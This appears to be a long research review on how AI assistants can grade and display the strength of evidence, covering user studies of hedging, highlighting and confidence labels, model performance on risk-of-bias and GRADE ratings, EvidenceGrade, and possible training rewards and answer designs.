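People were less willing to use the system when it hedged. On a five-point scale, their willingness was 2.91 with "I'm not sure, but" and 3.25 with plain answers. A company that judged the wording by how much people liked the product might remove the hedges, even though they made people more accurate.

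In the impersonal group, 52% thought the system was unsure because it had found conflicting or unreliable information or because the question was hard, compared with 41% in the first-person group. In the first-person group, 21% blamed the system's own limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. "It's not clear" therefore seems somewhat better for describing the state of the evidence, and "I'm not sure" for describing the model's confidence, but many readers don't make the distinction.

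### Coloured highlighting

An assistant can also mark the words or numbers it is unsure of. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping task in which participants had to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length.

In a first experiment with 90 people, those using an AI search tool took about half as long as those using an ordinary search engine, and did equally well when the tool was right. On a final question, where the tool tended to give a wrong figure for one car, 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search engine users. The two groups still rated their results as equally reliable.

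The second experiment gave 120 people the AI tool, with or without coloured highlighting. Numbers that the model had given a probability of 50% or less appeared in red. One group saw only the red highlighting, and another also saw the more probable numbers in green. On the question where the tool tended to be wrong, 26% chose the right car without highlighting, 53% with red alone and 58% with both colours. Most people who saw highlighting asked the tool again before deciding, while most of the others did not.

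The experiment's design favoured highlighting. Red marked the figures most likely to be wrong, and a second query usually produced the right one because the researchers had given the tool correct measurements for every query except the first. An ordinary assistant can state a wrong figure with high confidence and repeat it when asked again. The experiment shows that people will act on a good warning when checking is easy, but not that highlighting works in general.

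In Li and Aral's experiment, colour highlighting that showed the model's confidence lowered trust by 0.16 points. They report that it did so whether confidence was high or low, but their design can't show this because nobody saw green, the colour for high confidence, on its own. People saw either orange alone, for low confidence, or orange and green together.

Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. If people saw the two versions about equally often, an average fall of 0.16 means that orange alone lowered trust by about 0.3 points and the combination barely changed it. The results therefore fit a simpler explanation, that warnings lower trust and green roughly offsets the loss.

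A fall in trust may also have been the right response, because a reader who learns that other sources contradict a claim should usually trust it less. Li and Aral highlighted claims in orange when they had found conflicting evidence online, and told participants that orange meant Google had found content that probably differed from the statement, or no relevant content. However, people who saw highlighting spent about five seconds less on each question, so the colours did not lead them to read more carefully.

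In a 2025 experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers (cited in Warren, Eser and colleagues, *When Should I Trust This?*, 2026).

### What people think "confidence" means

Warren and colleagues combined interviews, a survey and a large experiment, all in the United States in 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes one of the chatbots in the survey.

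The interviews were with eight people aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. They looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects, with labels such as "85%" or "high confidence". All of them wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the number meant:

- the chance that the answer is correct
- the share of the answer that is accurate
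- how much of the answer comes from the cited source
- a sign that the chatbot has already checked its answer

None of these meanings refers to the certainty of the evidence, and several people switched between them during the same interview. The last meaning is the most dangerous, because someone who believes it has no reason to check anything. One participant said that if the chatbot was very confident, "you double-checked, you verified", so there would be no need to do it again.

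Most of the eight participants preferred percentages to words because numbers seemed more exact. Others called percentages vague because nothing explained how the chatbot had calculated them. Participants would mostly forgive low confidence in a right answer, but not high confidence in a wrong one. Many also wanted sources alongside the confidence label, ideally with the relevant passage quoted, so they could see what the label was based on.

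The survey covered 1,000 adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. For health and medical advice, 79% considered it important to know that a chatbot was unsure, compared with 59% for everyday information and 42% for games and role-play. About 95% said they verified answers some of the time, and only 14 people said they always did. They mostly searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. One of the least common methods was asking the chatbot how confident it was. Kim and colleagues' click records suggest that people may overstate how often they read sources.

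### The experiment with 5,151 people

Warren and colleagues then tested the labels on 5,151 chatbot users. Each person looked at one screenshot of a question and answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was about snake plant care, a simple physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Half the answers were wrong. The wrong medical answer recommended a starting dose five times too high.

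The researchers randomly assigned one of six displays:

- the answer alone
- a small label saying that confidence was high or low
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing that the answer had sources
- source icons plus a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach" or a warning that few sources gave the same instructions

High and low confidence appeared equally often with right and wrong answers, so confidence again did not indicate whether an answer was correct. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot, among other things, on five-point scales. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again.

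A high-confidence label raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77, a small effect of about 0.16 standard deviations. Right answers scored 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, so the label affected ratings about as much as correctness did, even though it carried no information. This was mainly because people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The format made little difference to trust. People trusted the chatbot most when they saw the small confidence label or the source icons, and least when they saw a percentage, but these differences were only 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations. No display produced significantly more or less trust than the answer alone. This comparison understates the effect of the confidence displays, because each one combined people who saw high confidence with people who saw low confidence, and their reactions partly cancelled out. Most of the interviewees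 preferred percentages, even though that format earned the least trust. Lower trust isn't necessarily a fault, since half the answers were wrong.

Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer significantly affected their trust. Trust was then 1.9 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Among people who had seen a confidence signal, trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer proved right and fell by 1.42 when it proved wrong. The fall tended to be larger after a high-confidence signal. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that chatbots should err towards low confidence, though Kim and colleagues' results show that too much caution can also leave readers with fewer correct answers.

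Confidence labels still matter even though their effect disappears once people learn the truth, because a label is only useful before then. Outside an experiment, nobody shows people the correct answer right after they read the AI's. Someone who takes the wrong dose of a supplement and feels no different may never find out, which would leave the label's small initial effect as the only one it has on them.

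### Scepticism towards medical answers

People were warier of the medical answer whichever display they saw. Those who saw a confidence signal rated its accuracy 3.60, compared with 3.73 for the gardening answer and 3.75 for the physics answer. Trust in the medical answer was 0.25 standard deviations lower than in the gardening answer and 0.15 lower than in the physics answer. This gap remained after people learned whether the answer was right.

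This caution is reasonable when a mistake could be dangerous, but people rated the medical answers lower in general, and the experiment found no sign that they were better at spotting a wrong dose than a wrong watering schedule. The experiment used only one question per topic. Both versions of the medical answer ended by advising people to consult a professional, which may itself have made them sound less certain.

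In Warren and colleagues' main test, the effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics. This doesn't support their report that confidence signals seemed to work less well for medical answers. In Li and Aral's study, links did not significantly raise trust in answers about vaccines or universal healthcare, but highlighting significantly lowered it for both.

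### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured and whether the signal was any use.

| Study and signal | Main outcome | Did the signal help identify wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Aral, links | Trust | No |
| Li and Aral, colours | Trust | It marked disputed claims |
| Ding and colleagues, links | Trust | No |
| Warren and colleagues, confidence and sources | Perceived accuracy and trust | No |
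| Kim and colleagues, hedges | Decisions and trust | No |
| Spatharioti and colleagues, colours | Decisions | Yes |
| Chanda and colleagues, citations | Decisions | Partly |

Trust ratings can fail to reflect a large change in behaviour. In the car experiment, highlighting doubled the share of people who avoided the tool's mistake, but their ratings of its reliability barely changed (4.1 out of 5 without colours, and 3.8 and 4.0 with them), so a survey of opinions alone would have shown no significant benefit. Li and Aral found a change in trust but did not give people a decision that could show whether the change was an improvement.

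When a signal appears at random, a study can measure only how readily people believe it, not how much a reliable signal would help. People who used such a signal for months might learn to ignore it, but participants in most of these studies saw between one and ten answers and never found out during the task which were wrong.

It also mattered whether people could check the answers. The car buyers could ask again, and Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web. People looking at a screenshot could do neither, so they could only change their opinion of the answer. The stakes were low for everyone, including the doctors, who weren't treating real patients. Someone deciding whether to stop a medicine might pay much more attention to a warning, or might be too anxious to consider it calmly.

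Several of the experiments also used old systems or unusually bad answers. Kim and colleagues collected their answers from Microsoft's search assistant in July 2023, and the car experiment with colours used GPT-3. Today's assistants make fewer mistakes, so people who reject an answer are more likely to be rejecting a right one than they were in tests where half the answers were wrong.

### Evidence grades remain untested in these studies

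None of the six studies tested an evidence grade, such as "low certainty", in a chatbot answer. Warren and colleagues came closest, by combining source icons with a sentence about whether experts or sources agree. People who saw this combination gave the highest ratings for having enough information to judge the answer, at 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for the confidence bubble. But agreement is not the same as strong evidence, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the sentence from that of the icons.

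Most of these experiments also scored answers only as right or wrong. A reader can reasonably accept "Magnesium may help older adults fall asleep sooner," but would be mistaken to believe it as firmly as a claim backed by large trials. To test an evidence grade, researchers would need to show people accurate answers, some based on weak evidence and some on strong, then measure whether the grade makes people's beliefs and decisions reflect that difference.

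## Whether models can grade evidence, and how they could be trained to

To show a grade beside a claim, an assistant can copy a published rating, judge the claim from memory, or read the relevant studies and rate them itself. Reviewers have published ratings for only a fraction of the questions people ask, so a general assistant would often have to produce its own ratings.

### Grading from memory

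*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether models can grade the evidence for a claim they see on its own. Tayebi Arasteh collected 45,134 short clinical claims from six public sources and, for the 20,611 that came with a rating of the evidence, converted the rating to a four-level scale from high to very low. In June 2026, Tayebi Arasteh had 22 open-weight models grade each claim on that scale. The models ranged from very small to 70 billion parameters, and some were specialised for medicine or step-by-step reasoning.

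Tayebi Arasteh also used a linear probe to examine the models' activations, the lists of numbers a language model computes as it reads text. A linear probe predicts a label from these numbers by calculating a weighted sum for each possible label and picking the label with the highest sum. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples and leave the model unchanged. If the probe then correctly predicts the labels of new sentences, the activations contain information about those labels, though the model may not use it.

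These are the median results on 3,093 claims that the probes had not seen:

| Measure | Linear probe | Grade the model stated |
|---|---|---|
| Right grade (random guessing gives 25%) | 47% | 22% |
| Rank correlation with the labelled grade | 0.34 | −0.03 |

Showing the models eight worked examples barely helped. Six of the 22 models gave no usable grades without examples, so the figures for stated grades exclude them.

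Tayebi Arasteh's conclusion that the models carry a signal of evidence strength they don't express is much stronger than the study's data support. If it held, training would be easier, because developers would only have to teach a model to state what its activations already contain.

The 47% is slightly below the 48.5% that a program would have scored by answering "low" every time, since 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that label. A second probe, which flagged claims with low or very low grades, was right 70.6% of the time, but flagging every claim would have been right 73% of the time. The probes did detect some information about the grades, since the AUROC for the four grades was about 0.72, where random ordering gives 0.5.

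The probes mostly detected vocabulary. A program that only counted words and word fragments reached an AUROC of 0.79, higher than the probe for any of the 22 models, and adding a model's activations to the word counts never helped. The smallest model gave the best probe. When Tayebi Arasteh trained probes on claims from two grading systems and tested them on a third, the AUROC fell to 0.52. Pushing the activations toward a higher or lower grade changed how certain the models sounded no more than pushing them in a random direction did.

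The labels are also doubtful. About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, a database that processes trial reports automatically. A program had estimated the probability that each trial had a low risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh ranked the trials by that estimate and labelled the top quarter "moderate", the middle half "low" and the bottom quarter "very low". "Very low" here means that one trial ranked badly within one database, whereas a GRADE rating covers all the studies on a question. An expert couldn't work out the grade from the text of a claim either, for example "Polished surfaces showed insignificantly higher surface roughness than glazed surfaces", which was labelled "very low". Since the program made its estimates from the text of trial reports, a word counter may have done well partly by reproducing those estimates.

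Of the 513 claims labeled "high", 395 describe practices that a trial later overturned, and they keep the grade the practice seemed to deserve before the trial. For example, a text reporting that lockable pesticide containers did not reduce self-poisoning in rural Sri Lanka is labeled "high". The study also converts the US Preventive Services Task Force's C grade to "low" and its D grade to "very low", although the Task Force can give either grade when it is highly certain about the benefit.

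The finding about stated grades is still a useful warning that an assistant grading a claim from memory could well produce a label that looks informative but isn't. However, the models tested saw only the claim, not the studies behind it, and none was a leading commercial model with web search. Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that better prompts or a little training might narrow the gap.

### Judging the risk of bias in a trial

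Giving the model the trial report is a fairer test. Most of this research covers risk of bias, one of the five reasons for lowering a GRADE rating. Reviewers often use a Cochrane tool called RoB 2, which has five parts: randomisation, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting. For each part, the reviewer answers short questions about the trial, such as whether the researchers concealed the random sequence. A flow chart then converts the answers into a rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk".

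Huang, Lai and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's risk-of-bias ratings of 40 trials with Cochrane's published ratings and with those of three reviewers they had trained (*Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, 2025). Lai, Lin and Liu ran OpenAI's o3-mini-high twice on 29 trials (*Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, 2026). Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues gave ChatGPT-o3 one trial from each of 50 published reviews, and had a panel of three people rate the same trials without seeing the original ratings (*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, 2026).

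| Study | What it compared | Model's agreement with people | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Ratings of the separate parts | 65% with Cochrane, 74% with their own reviewers | Cochrane and the reviewers agreed on about 82% |
| Lai and colleagues | "Low risk" or not, for each part | 73% and 76% with Cochrane | Always answering "low risk" would give 79% |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Overall rating of the trial | 36% with the original reviewers, 46% with the panel | The original reviewers and the panel agreed on 54% |

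The last column matters because whether an accuracy of 75% is good depends on how often people agree, or how well a constant answer would do. In Lai, Lin and Liu's study, the model did slightly worse than it would have by answering "low risk" every time, though that answer would never have found a flawed trial. The model found 61% of the problems in its first run and 53% in its second.

People disagree so much that some of the model's apparent errors may be reasonable judgements. Gandhi and colleagues' panel rated 22% of the trials as high risk, compared with 12% for the original reviewers and 34% for ChatGPT-o3. Panel members gave the same overall rating only 70% of the time before they discussed it. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (2025) reports that ChatGPT-4o's agreement with reviewers on the overall rating was well above the lowest figures published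 for pairs of human reviewers, but clearly below the highest, around 80%.

The models seem to be better at finding facts than at weighing them. Lai, Lin and Liu traced 74 disagreements with Cochrane. In 55 of them, the model had extracted the same information as the reviewers but drawn a different conclusion. Huang and colleagues found that Claude sometimes answered the short questions correctly and then gave a rating that didn't follow from its answers. When they applied the flow chart to those answers themselves, agreement with their reviewers on one part of the tool rose from 55% to 95%. (The reviewers had rated 19 of the 20 trials "high risk" on that part, so a constant answer would also have scored 95%. The gain shows that the flow chart removed a mistake, but not that the model can tell good trials from bad ones.)

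The models' clearest advantage is speed, with Claude taking about two minutes per trial compared with more than half an hour for a human reviewer. All these tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may do much better.

### From single trials to a GRADE rating

A full GRADE rating is harder because it combines several judgements about a whole set of studies. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) describes a semi-automated tool called URSE, tested on 115 Cochrane reviews. URSE gave the same grade as human raters 63.2% of the time (kappa 0.44, or moderate agreement).

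Its results show how small errors add up. URSE was right 97% of the time about whether there were enough participants, 90% about inconsistency between trials, 98% about the quality of the review's methods and 73% about risk of bias. If these errors were independent and any one of them spoiled the grade, the final grade would be right about 62% of the time (0.97 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.73), which is close to the actual figure. URSE was least accurate on risk of bias, so better models could improve the whole rating by improving that step. But counting participants is only part of judging imprecision, and the four checks don't cover indirectness, which depends on who is asking.

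*GUIDE* (2026), a system for writing clinical guidelines, extracts data from studies, pools the results, and has two AI agents separately rate each outcome for risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness and imprecision. If the ratings differ, an expert decides. This is a sensible use of experts' time, but it catches only mistakes that the agents don't share. For example, Mah and Pitre marked down the magnesium trials for not explaining their blinding. If both agents accepted the term "double-blind" without an explanation, they would agree on a grade that Mah and Pitre would have rejected.

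Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's main developers, argued in a January 2026 article for the EBHC Conference that AI tools can help with technical tasks but can't yet replace the deliberation GRADE requires. Guyatt is obviously attached to the method, but the risk-of-bias results fit his view, at least for the models tested so far. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026) calls for clearer reporting standards and stronger safeguards before reviewers routinely rely on such models.

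### Accepting impossible evidence

A grader also needs to notice when something is badly wrong with a study. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* by putting absurd treatments into real trial reports. They started with 203 questions from MedEvidence, which *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) introduced to compare models' conclusions with those of Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with a treatment, and comes with the relevant trial reports.

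The researchers changed only the name of the treatment, replacing it throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illegal drug such as mustard gas or heroin. Nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain".

The models often chose "uncertain" for the absurd treatments when they had no trial reports, but when given the reports, they mostly gave the same answers as for the real treatment. Even when a prompt told the models to be sceptical, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers rose by as much as 13 percentage points on average. For toxic substances, up to 80% of responses showed no sign that the model had noticed a problem. Some models explained the absurdity away. One suggested that a SIM card might be a "flat, possibly absorbable or minimal space-occupying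 material".

In one small model, the activations for the word "toaster" came to resemble those for a real treatment after the word appeared about six times in an altered trial report. This did not happen when the word appeared in unrelated sentences from medical trials. Adding a second model to flag suspicious evidence helped only slightly.

The test is somewhat harsh. The questions began with words such as "Given these studies", so a model that answered "higher" had correctly reported what the text said. A careful person might give the same answer but add that the text must be wrong. The models' failure to add this should worry anyone who wants a model to grade evidence.

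GRADE wouldn't necessarily catch a forged trial either. Its five reasons for lowering a grade don't include an impossible result, because it relies on reviewers to exclude such studies before grading begins. An automated grader would need a separate check for retractions, suspicious data and conflicts with well-established knowledge. That check would have to be applied cautiously, since surprising results are sometimes right. The finding that heart-rhythm drugs killed patients would have seemed implausible to many doctors in the 1980s.

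### EvidenceGrade

At least one company already grades evidence automatically. OpenEvidence runs an AI search engine for clinicians, and Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* reports that more than 690,000 licensed US physicians use it. In July 2026 the company added EvidenceGrade, which shows a letter grade for the strength of the literature behind each answer. OpenEvidence (2026) describes EvidenceGrade as a novel method that builds on GRADE and covers the many questions that have no formal rating.

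Daniel Nadler, the company's chief executive, explained the method to Fierce Healthcare. The system first decides whether a question is suitable for grading. It then scores all the papers it has retrieved for quality, certainty and relevance. A trained model weighs the study designs, how consistent and precise the results are, and how directly they apply to the question. The letters have these meanings:

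| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | The best study designs achievable for the question, such as randomised trials, rigorous reviews, good prospective cohorts, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Appropriate designs with notable limitations, such as modest samples or surrogate outcomes |
| C | Narrative reviews, expert opinion, or better designs with several serious limitations |
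| D | Case reports, laboratory work or reasoning from a mechanism |
| U | No grade possible |

The GRADE Working Group formed in 2000 because its members were dissatisfied with existing grading systems. It has set criteria for when raters can say they used GRADE. They should assess the certainty of the evidence for each important outcome separately, consider every reason GRADE lists for raising or lowering a rating, and use GRADE's levels of certainty and definitions. Ideally, they should work from systematic reviews.

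By Nadler's description, EvidenceGrade differs from GRADE in several ways. It gives one letter to the evidence behind an answer, so a drug with well-studied benefits and poorly studied harms might get a single A. It grades the papers that a search retrieved, which may not be all the relevant ones, and Nadler's list of factors doesn't include publication bias. It defines its levels mainly by study design, while GRADE's levels describe how close the estimate is likely to be to the true effect. OpenEvidence says only that its method builds on GRADE, not that it meets GRADE's criteria, but a busy doctor may not notice the distinction.

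The definition of an A causes two further problems. "Best achievable" depends on the question, so a good cohort study could get an A when nobody can run a trial, even if it would rate low under GRADE. An A can also rest on a guideline's strong recommendation, which measures something closer to consensus. The advice on choking could therefore get an A despite its very weak evidence.

The magnesium trials show how much the letter grade could depend on judgement. Mah and Pitre rated the evidence on falling asleep as low. Under OpenEvidence's definitions, two small randomised trials could get a B because their samples are modest, or a C if the unclear randomisation counts as a second serious limitation. Fierce Healthcare describes B as "moderate" evidence, one level above Mah and Pitre's grade.

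Neither the company's announcement nor Nadler's account includes figures on how often the letters match the judgement of trained raters, or whether doctors make better decisions when they see the letters. Samuel Finlayson, who helped lead the work, calls the release "a starting point". A convincing test would take outcomes that Cochrane has newly graded, hide the Cochrane review from the system, and compare the system's letters with the published grades. It would also report how well always giving a B would do and how well two human teams agree on the same questions.

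Trip Database's *From GRADE to AskTrip* (2026) describes another commercial approach, which scores the strength of the evidence separately from the quality of the answer. In its example, a user asks whether 10% salicylic acid in yellow soft paraffin is the same as ordinary petroleum jelly. There was almost no direct evidence, so evidence strength scored 1. The answer's quality scored 3 because it explained the chemical difference and acknowledged the lack of studies. Separate scores matter for training as well, because penalizing a model whenever the evidence is weak could teach it to overstate the evidence.

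### Training on published grades

The most direct way to teach a model to grade evidence is to train it to match existing grades. Cochrane reviews contain thousands of them, often with the reason for each downgrade. Researchers have extracted these grades and trained a system to predict both the overall rating and the reasons. None of the studies described here has used them as rewards to train a general chat assistant.

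Such a reward should punish distant mistakes more than near ones. Calling very low evidence "low" may do little harm, while calling it "high" could lead someone to rely on a treatment that doesn't work. The ranked probability score, which Edward Epstein proposed in 1969 for weather forecasts, does this. The model gives a probability to each grade, and the score compares running totals:

*ranked probability score = sum over the first three grades of (predicted running total − actual running total)²*

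The running totals start at very low and add low, then moderate. Suppose the published grade is very low, so the actual running total is 1 at every step. Here are two models that each give the right grade a probability of 30%:

| Model's prediction | Running totals | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% very low, 70% low | 0.3, 1, 1 | 0.49 |
| 30% very low, 70% high | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.47 |

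The second model's penalty is three times as large. A score that ignored the order of the grades and added up the squared error for each one would give both models 0.98. Like the Brier score in the calibration rewards, the ranked probability score gives the best average result to a model that states its true probabilities. It can also handle disagreement between raters. If two of three teams rate the evidence low and one rates it very low, training on all three labels teaches the model to put about 67% on low and 33% on very low.

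Published grades go out of date. In April 2020, the evidence on hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 would have been graded very low. The RECOVERY trial later provided strong evidence that the drug doesn't reduce deaths among hospitalised patients, but a model that had memorised the old grade would still present the question as open. Trainers could reduce this problem by giving the model the studies the reviewers had when they made their rating, so that it learns to grade what it reads instead of memorising a label for each treatment.

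Another weakness is that reviewers choose which questions to grade. They seldom publish a rating when there is nothing to rate, as with the question of whether magnesium glycinate works better than citrate. A model trained only on graded outcomes would rarely see such questions and might rate the evidence "low", which wrongly suggests that a trial exists. The training set would need to include questions with no adequate studies and allow "no evidence found" as an answer.

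Tayebi Arasteh's results suggest that a model's reliance on learned phrasing could be the hardest problem to notice. Cochrane reviews use GRADE's standard wording, so a model could infer the grade from a verb such as "may reduce" without considering the studies. It would score well on other Cochrane reviews but fail on a supplement company's web page, where "reduces" might describe a trial of 12 people. Removing the standard phrases before training would help. A test could also include pairs of claims with similar wording but different grades, such as magnesium for cramps (high certainty of little or no effect on one outcome) and magnesium for insomnia (low certainty).

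A model trained on grades from both strict and lenient teams would also learn something like an average of their standards.

### Rubrics written by doctors

A rubric can reward an answer for describing evidence well without requiring a formal grade. The best-known example in medicine is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 doctors helped write 48,562 criteria for judging the replies. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to ten points, and another model checks which criteria a reply meets:

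*score = points for the criteria met ÷ highest possible points*

An invented rubric for the question about magnesium might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that the trials in insomnia are few and small | +8 |
| States that no trial has compared glycinate with citrate | +6 |
| Mentions cognitive behavioural therapy for long-standing insomnia | +6 |
| Presents the effect on GABA as the established explanation | −5 |

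The invented four-sentence chat answer about magnesium would score 1 point out of 20 (6 − 5), or 5%. An answer that met all three positive criteria and described the mechanism as a hypothesis would score 100%.

Developers can use rubrics like those in the HealthBench test as rewards in training. Anisha Gunjal and colleagues did so in 2025 and raised a small model's HealthBench score. One of HealthBench's seven themes is how a model responds under uncertainty, but that isn't the same as grading evidence. A model could also get a good overall score mostly by giving accurate facts and sensible advice about when to see a doctor.

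The obvious risk is that a model learns to add "the evidence is limited" to everything. The phrase would earn eight points on the magnesium question and might lose none on a question about smoking, unless the rubric there deducts points for needless doubt. Rubrics also go out of date. If a criterion requires the statement that "no trial has compared" the two forms, a correct answer will score lower once someone runs the trial. Each rubric covers only the question it was written for, so the model has to generalise from the doctors' examples to subjects they never considered.

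### Rewards for staying close to the sources

A third approach rewards a model when the documents it retrieved support its answer. EvidenceRL, a method published in 2026, combines such a reward with one for correct answers. Developers can apply the reward for support to questions that nobody has graded, because an automatic judge can compare any sentence with any page.

This should reduce invented claims and poor citations, but it doesn't teach a model to tell strong evidence from weak. A faithful report of the small French study of hydroxychloroquine, for example, would get the highest score for support. Rewarding models for staying close to the documents could even strengthen the tendency Mo and colleagues found, which was to accept any claim about a toaster that appeared in a trial report.

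A more promising variation would reward a model for reporting the facts on which a grade depends, though this is so far only an inference from the studies above. Before giving a grade, the model would have to state the number of trials and participants, whether the researchers assigned people at random, the confidence interval, and how the participants differed from the person asking. A program could check most of these facts against the documents. Fixed rules could then handle the mechanical steps, as the flow chart did for Claude's answers about risk of bias.

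For magnesium and falling asleep, the model would have to find two trials, 55 people, and an interval from 7.4 to 27.3 minutes before it could grade the evidence "low". A reader who doubted the grade could then check the same facts. Some judgements would still be open, such as whether unexplained randomisation should lower the grade by one level or two, and a model could learn to report the facts accurately while giving a grade that doesn't depend on them. Trainers could test for this by changing one fact at a time. If the number of participants rises from 55 to 5,500, the interval narrows to match, and the reasons for a "low" grade disappear, the grade should rise.

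## Ways to show evidence strength in an answer, and the objections to them

An assistant that could grade evidence reliably would still have to show the grades in a form that people notice and understand. The invented magnesium answer is a good test for any design because it mixes advice that experts agree on, an effect with weak evidence, a speculative mechanism and a claim with no evidence.

### Wording inside each sentence

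An assistant can rewrite the answer so that each sentence includes its own evidential status:

> Magnesium may slightly ease insomnia symptoms in adults, but researchers are not very confident because most trials are small. It might work by strengthening the brain's calming GABA signals, though this idea comes mostly from laboratory and animal studies. No trial seems to have compared glycinate with citrate or oxide for sleep, so nobody knows which form is best. Sleep specialists broadly agree that cognitive behavioural therapy is the most effective treatment for long-standing insomnia.

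This version needs no symbols, and its warnings remain if someone copies a sentence or hears it read aloud. It also replaces the unsupported advice about glycinate instead of leaving it in with a warning. It is longer, at 80 words compared with 43 in the original.

"May" is GRADE's standard word for low certainty, but readers in the experiments on cautious wording hardly noticed such verbs. They did better with plain statements such as "researchers are not very confident", so that statement probably matters more than the verb. This design also makes the claims hard to compare. Someone who skims the paragraph for the name of a supplement could still conclude that magnesium eases insomnia.

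### A label on each claim

Here are the original sentences with a label beside each:

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| Magnesium modestly eases insomnia symptoms in adults who sleep poorly. | Low certainty: mostly small trials |
| It works by strengthening the brain's calming GABA signals. | Speculative: laboratory and animal studies |
| Magnesium glycinate is the best form for sleep, ahead of citrate and oxide. | No evidence found |
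| For long-standing insomnia, cognitive behavioural therapy is the most effective treatment. | Broad expert agreement |

Readers can now see at a glance that the last claim has the best support. But the labels use different scales, and "broad expert agreement" doesn't show how strong the evidence for the therapy is. The glycinate sentence also contradicts its label, because it recommends a product and the label marks that recommendation as unsupported. An assistant should rewrite or delete a sentence like that.

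*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared labels on every sentence with highlights on only the doubtful words and passages. The 18 participants, aged 18 to 26, checked long answers that a small open model had written about people, events or scientific topics. They could check only five items in each answer before passing it to an imaginary teammate. In one version, the labels rated each sentence's estimated support as low, medium or high. In the other, the U-Lens system ranked the highlights and explained what might be wrong with each and how to check it.

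| Measure | Label on every sentence | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks, out of five, spent on items with no error | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Right judgements about checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Mental demand, 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 3.9 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the difference in correct judgements. Participants complained that the sentence labels flagged too many sentences and didn't show them where to start.

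The drawback of U-Lens was that some people stopped reading the unmarked sentences. One participant said that if an unmarked sentence contained an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". U-Lens differed from the labels in several ways, so the study can't show which feature helped. The study also didn't test a version without cues. Both designs relied on a program's estimate of whether each statement was true, so they were built to catch factual errors, not true statements with weak evidence.

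### One grade for the whole answer

The assistant could keep the original four sentences and add one line, "Strength of evidence: low." Readers can take this in quickly, but no single grade fits all the claims. "Low" is about right for magnesium's effect, but it overstates the evidence for the claim about glycinate and far understates the evidence for cognitive behavioural therapy. Grading every answer by its weakest claim would give most long answers a poor grade, while grading only the main claim would lead readers to apply that grade to the other claims.

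Readers can also misunderstand what the grade applies to. Trip Database (2026) describes a clinician who asked AskTrip, its question-answering tool for clinicians, about radiation therapy for osteoarthritis. The answer said that the evidence was limited and indirect and that the treatment was still investigational, but a green box beside it read "Good". The clinician and a medical student at first thought the green meant that AskTrip's answer was more favourable to the treatment than the answer from another tool they were using. The box actually indicated confidence in the cautious answer.

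A librarian said that the mistake was predictable, because Trip's original search engine already used colours to show where a source falls in the hierarchy of evidence. Another suggested replacing the graphic with a written line directly below the summary, such as "Confidence in this evidence summary is limited".

Within about ten days the company had replaced the coloured overall score with two ratings in a neutral style, according to Trip Database's *User feedback on the AskTrip Answer Score* (2026). "Evidence base" covers how strong and directly relevant the evidence is, and "answer quality" covers how well the answer addresses the question and reflects that evidence, including its limits. The company made the change after comments from a few users and reports no test of whether people understand the new version better.

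Separate ratings for quality and evidence can show that a good answer is based on weak evidence. Trip Database, for example, rated an answer about salicylic acid 3 out of 3 for quality but only 1 for evidence. The reworded magnesium answer would also deserve a much higher quality rating than the original, although the evidence is identical. But two ratings for the whole answer can't show that its advice on therapy is much better supported than its advice on glycinate.

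### A panel that opens

An assistant can also keep the short answer and put the details in a panel:

| Claim | Evidence | Gaps and contrary results |
|---|---|---|
| Magnesium modestly eases insomnia symptoms | A trial of 155 adults found a small, barely significant benefit; a review rated older trials low or very low | One older trial slightly favoured the placebo |
| It strengthens GABA signals | Laboratory work on receptors and a study of rats | No adequate test in people |
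| Glycinate is the best form | None | The 155-person trial compared it only with a placebo |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy works best | A 2021 guideline from sleep specialists | The panel gives no grade for the certainty of the evidence |

Of the four designs, the panel shows readers the most, but only if they open it. Few might, since participants in earlier experiments seldom opened links.

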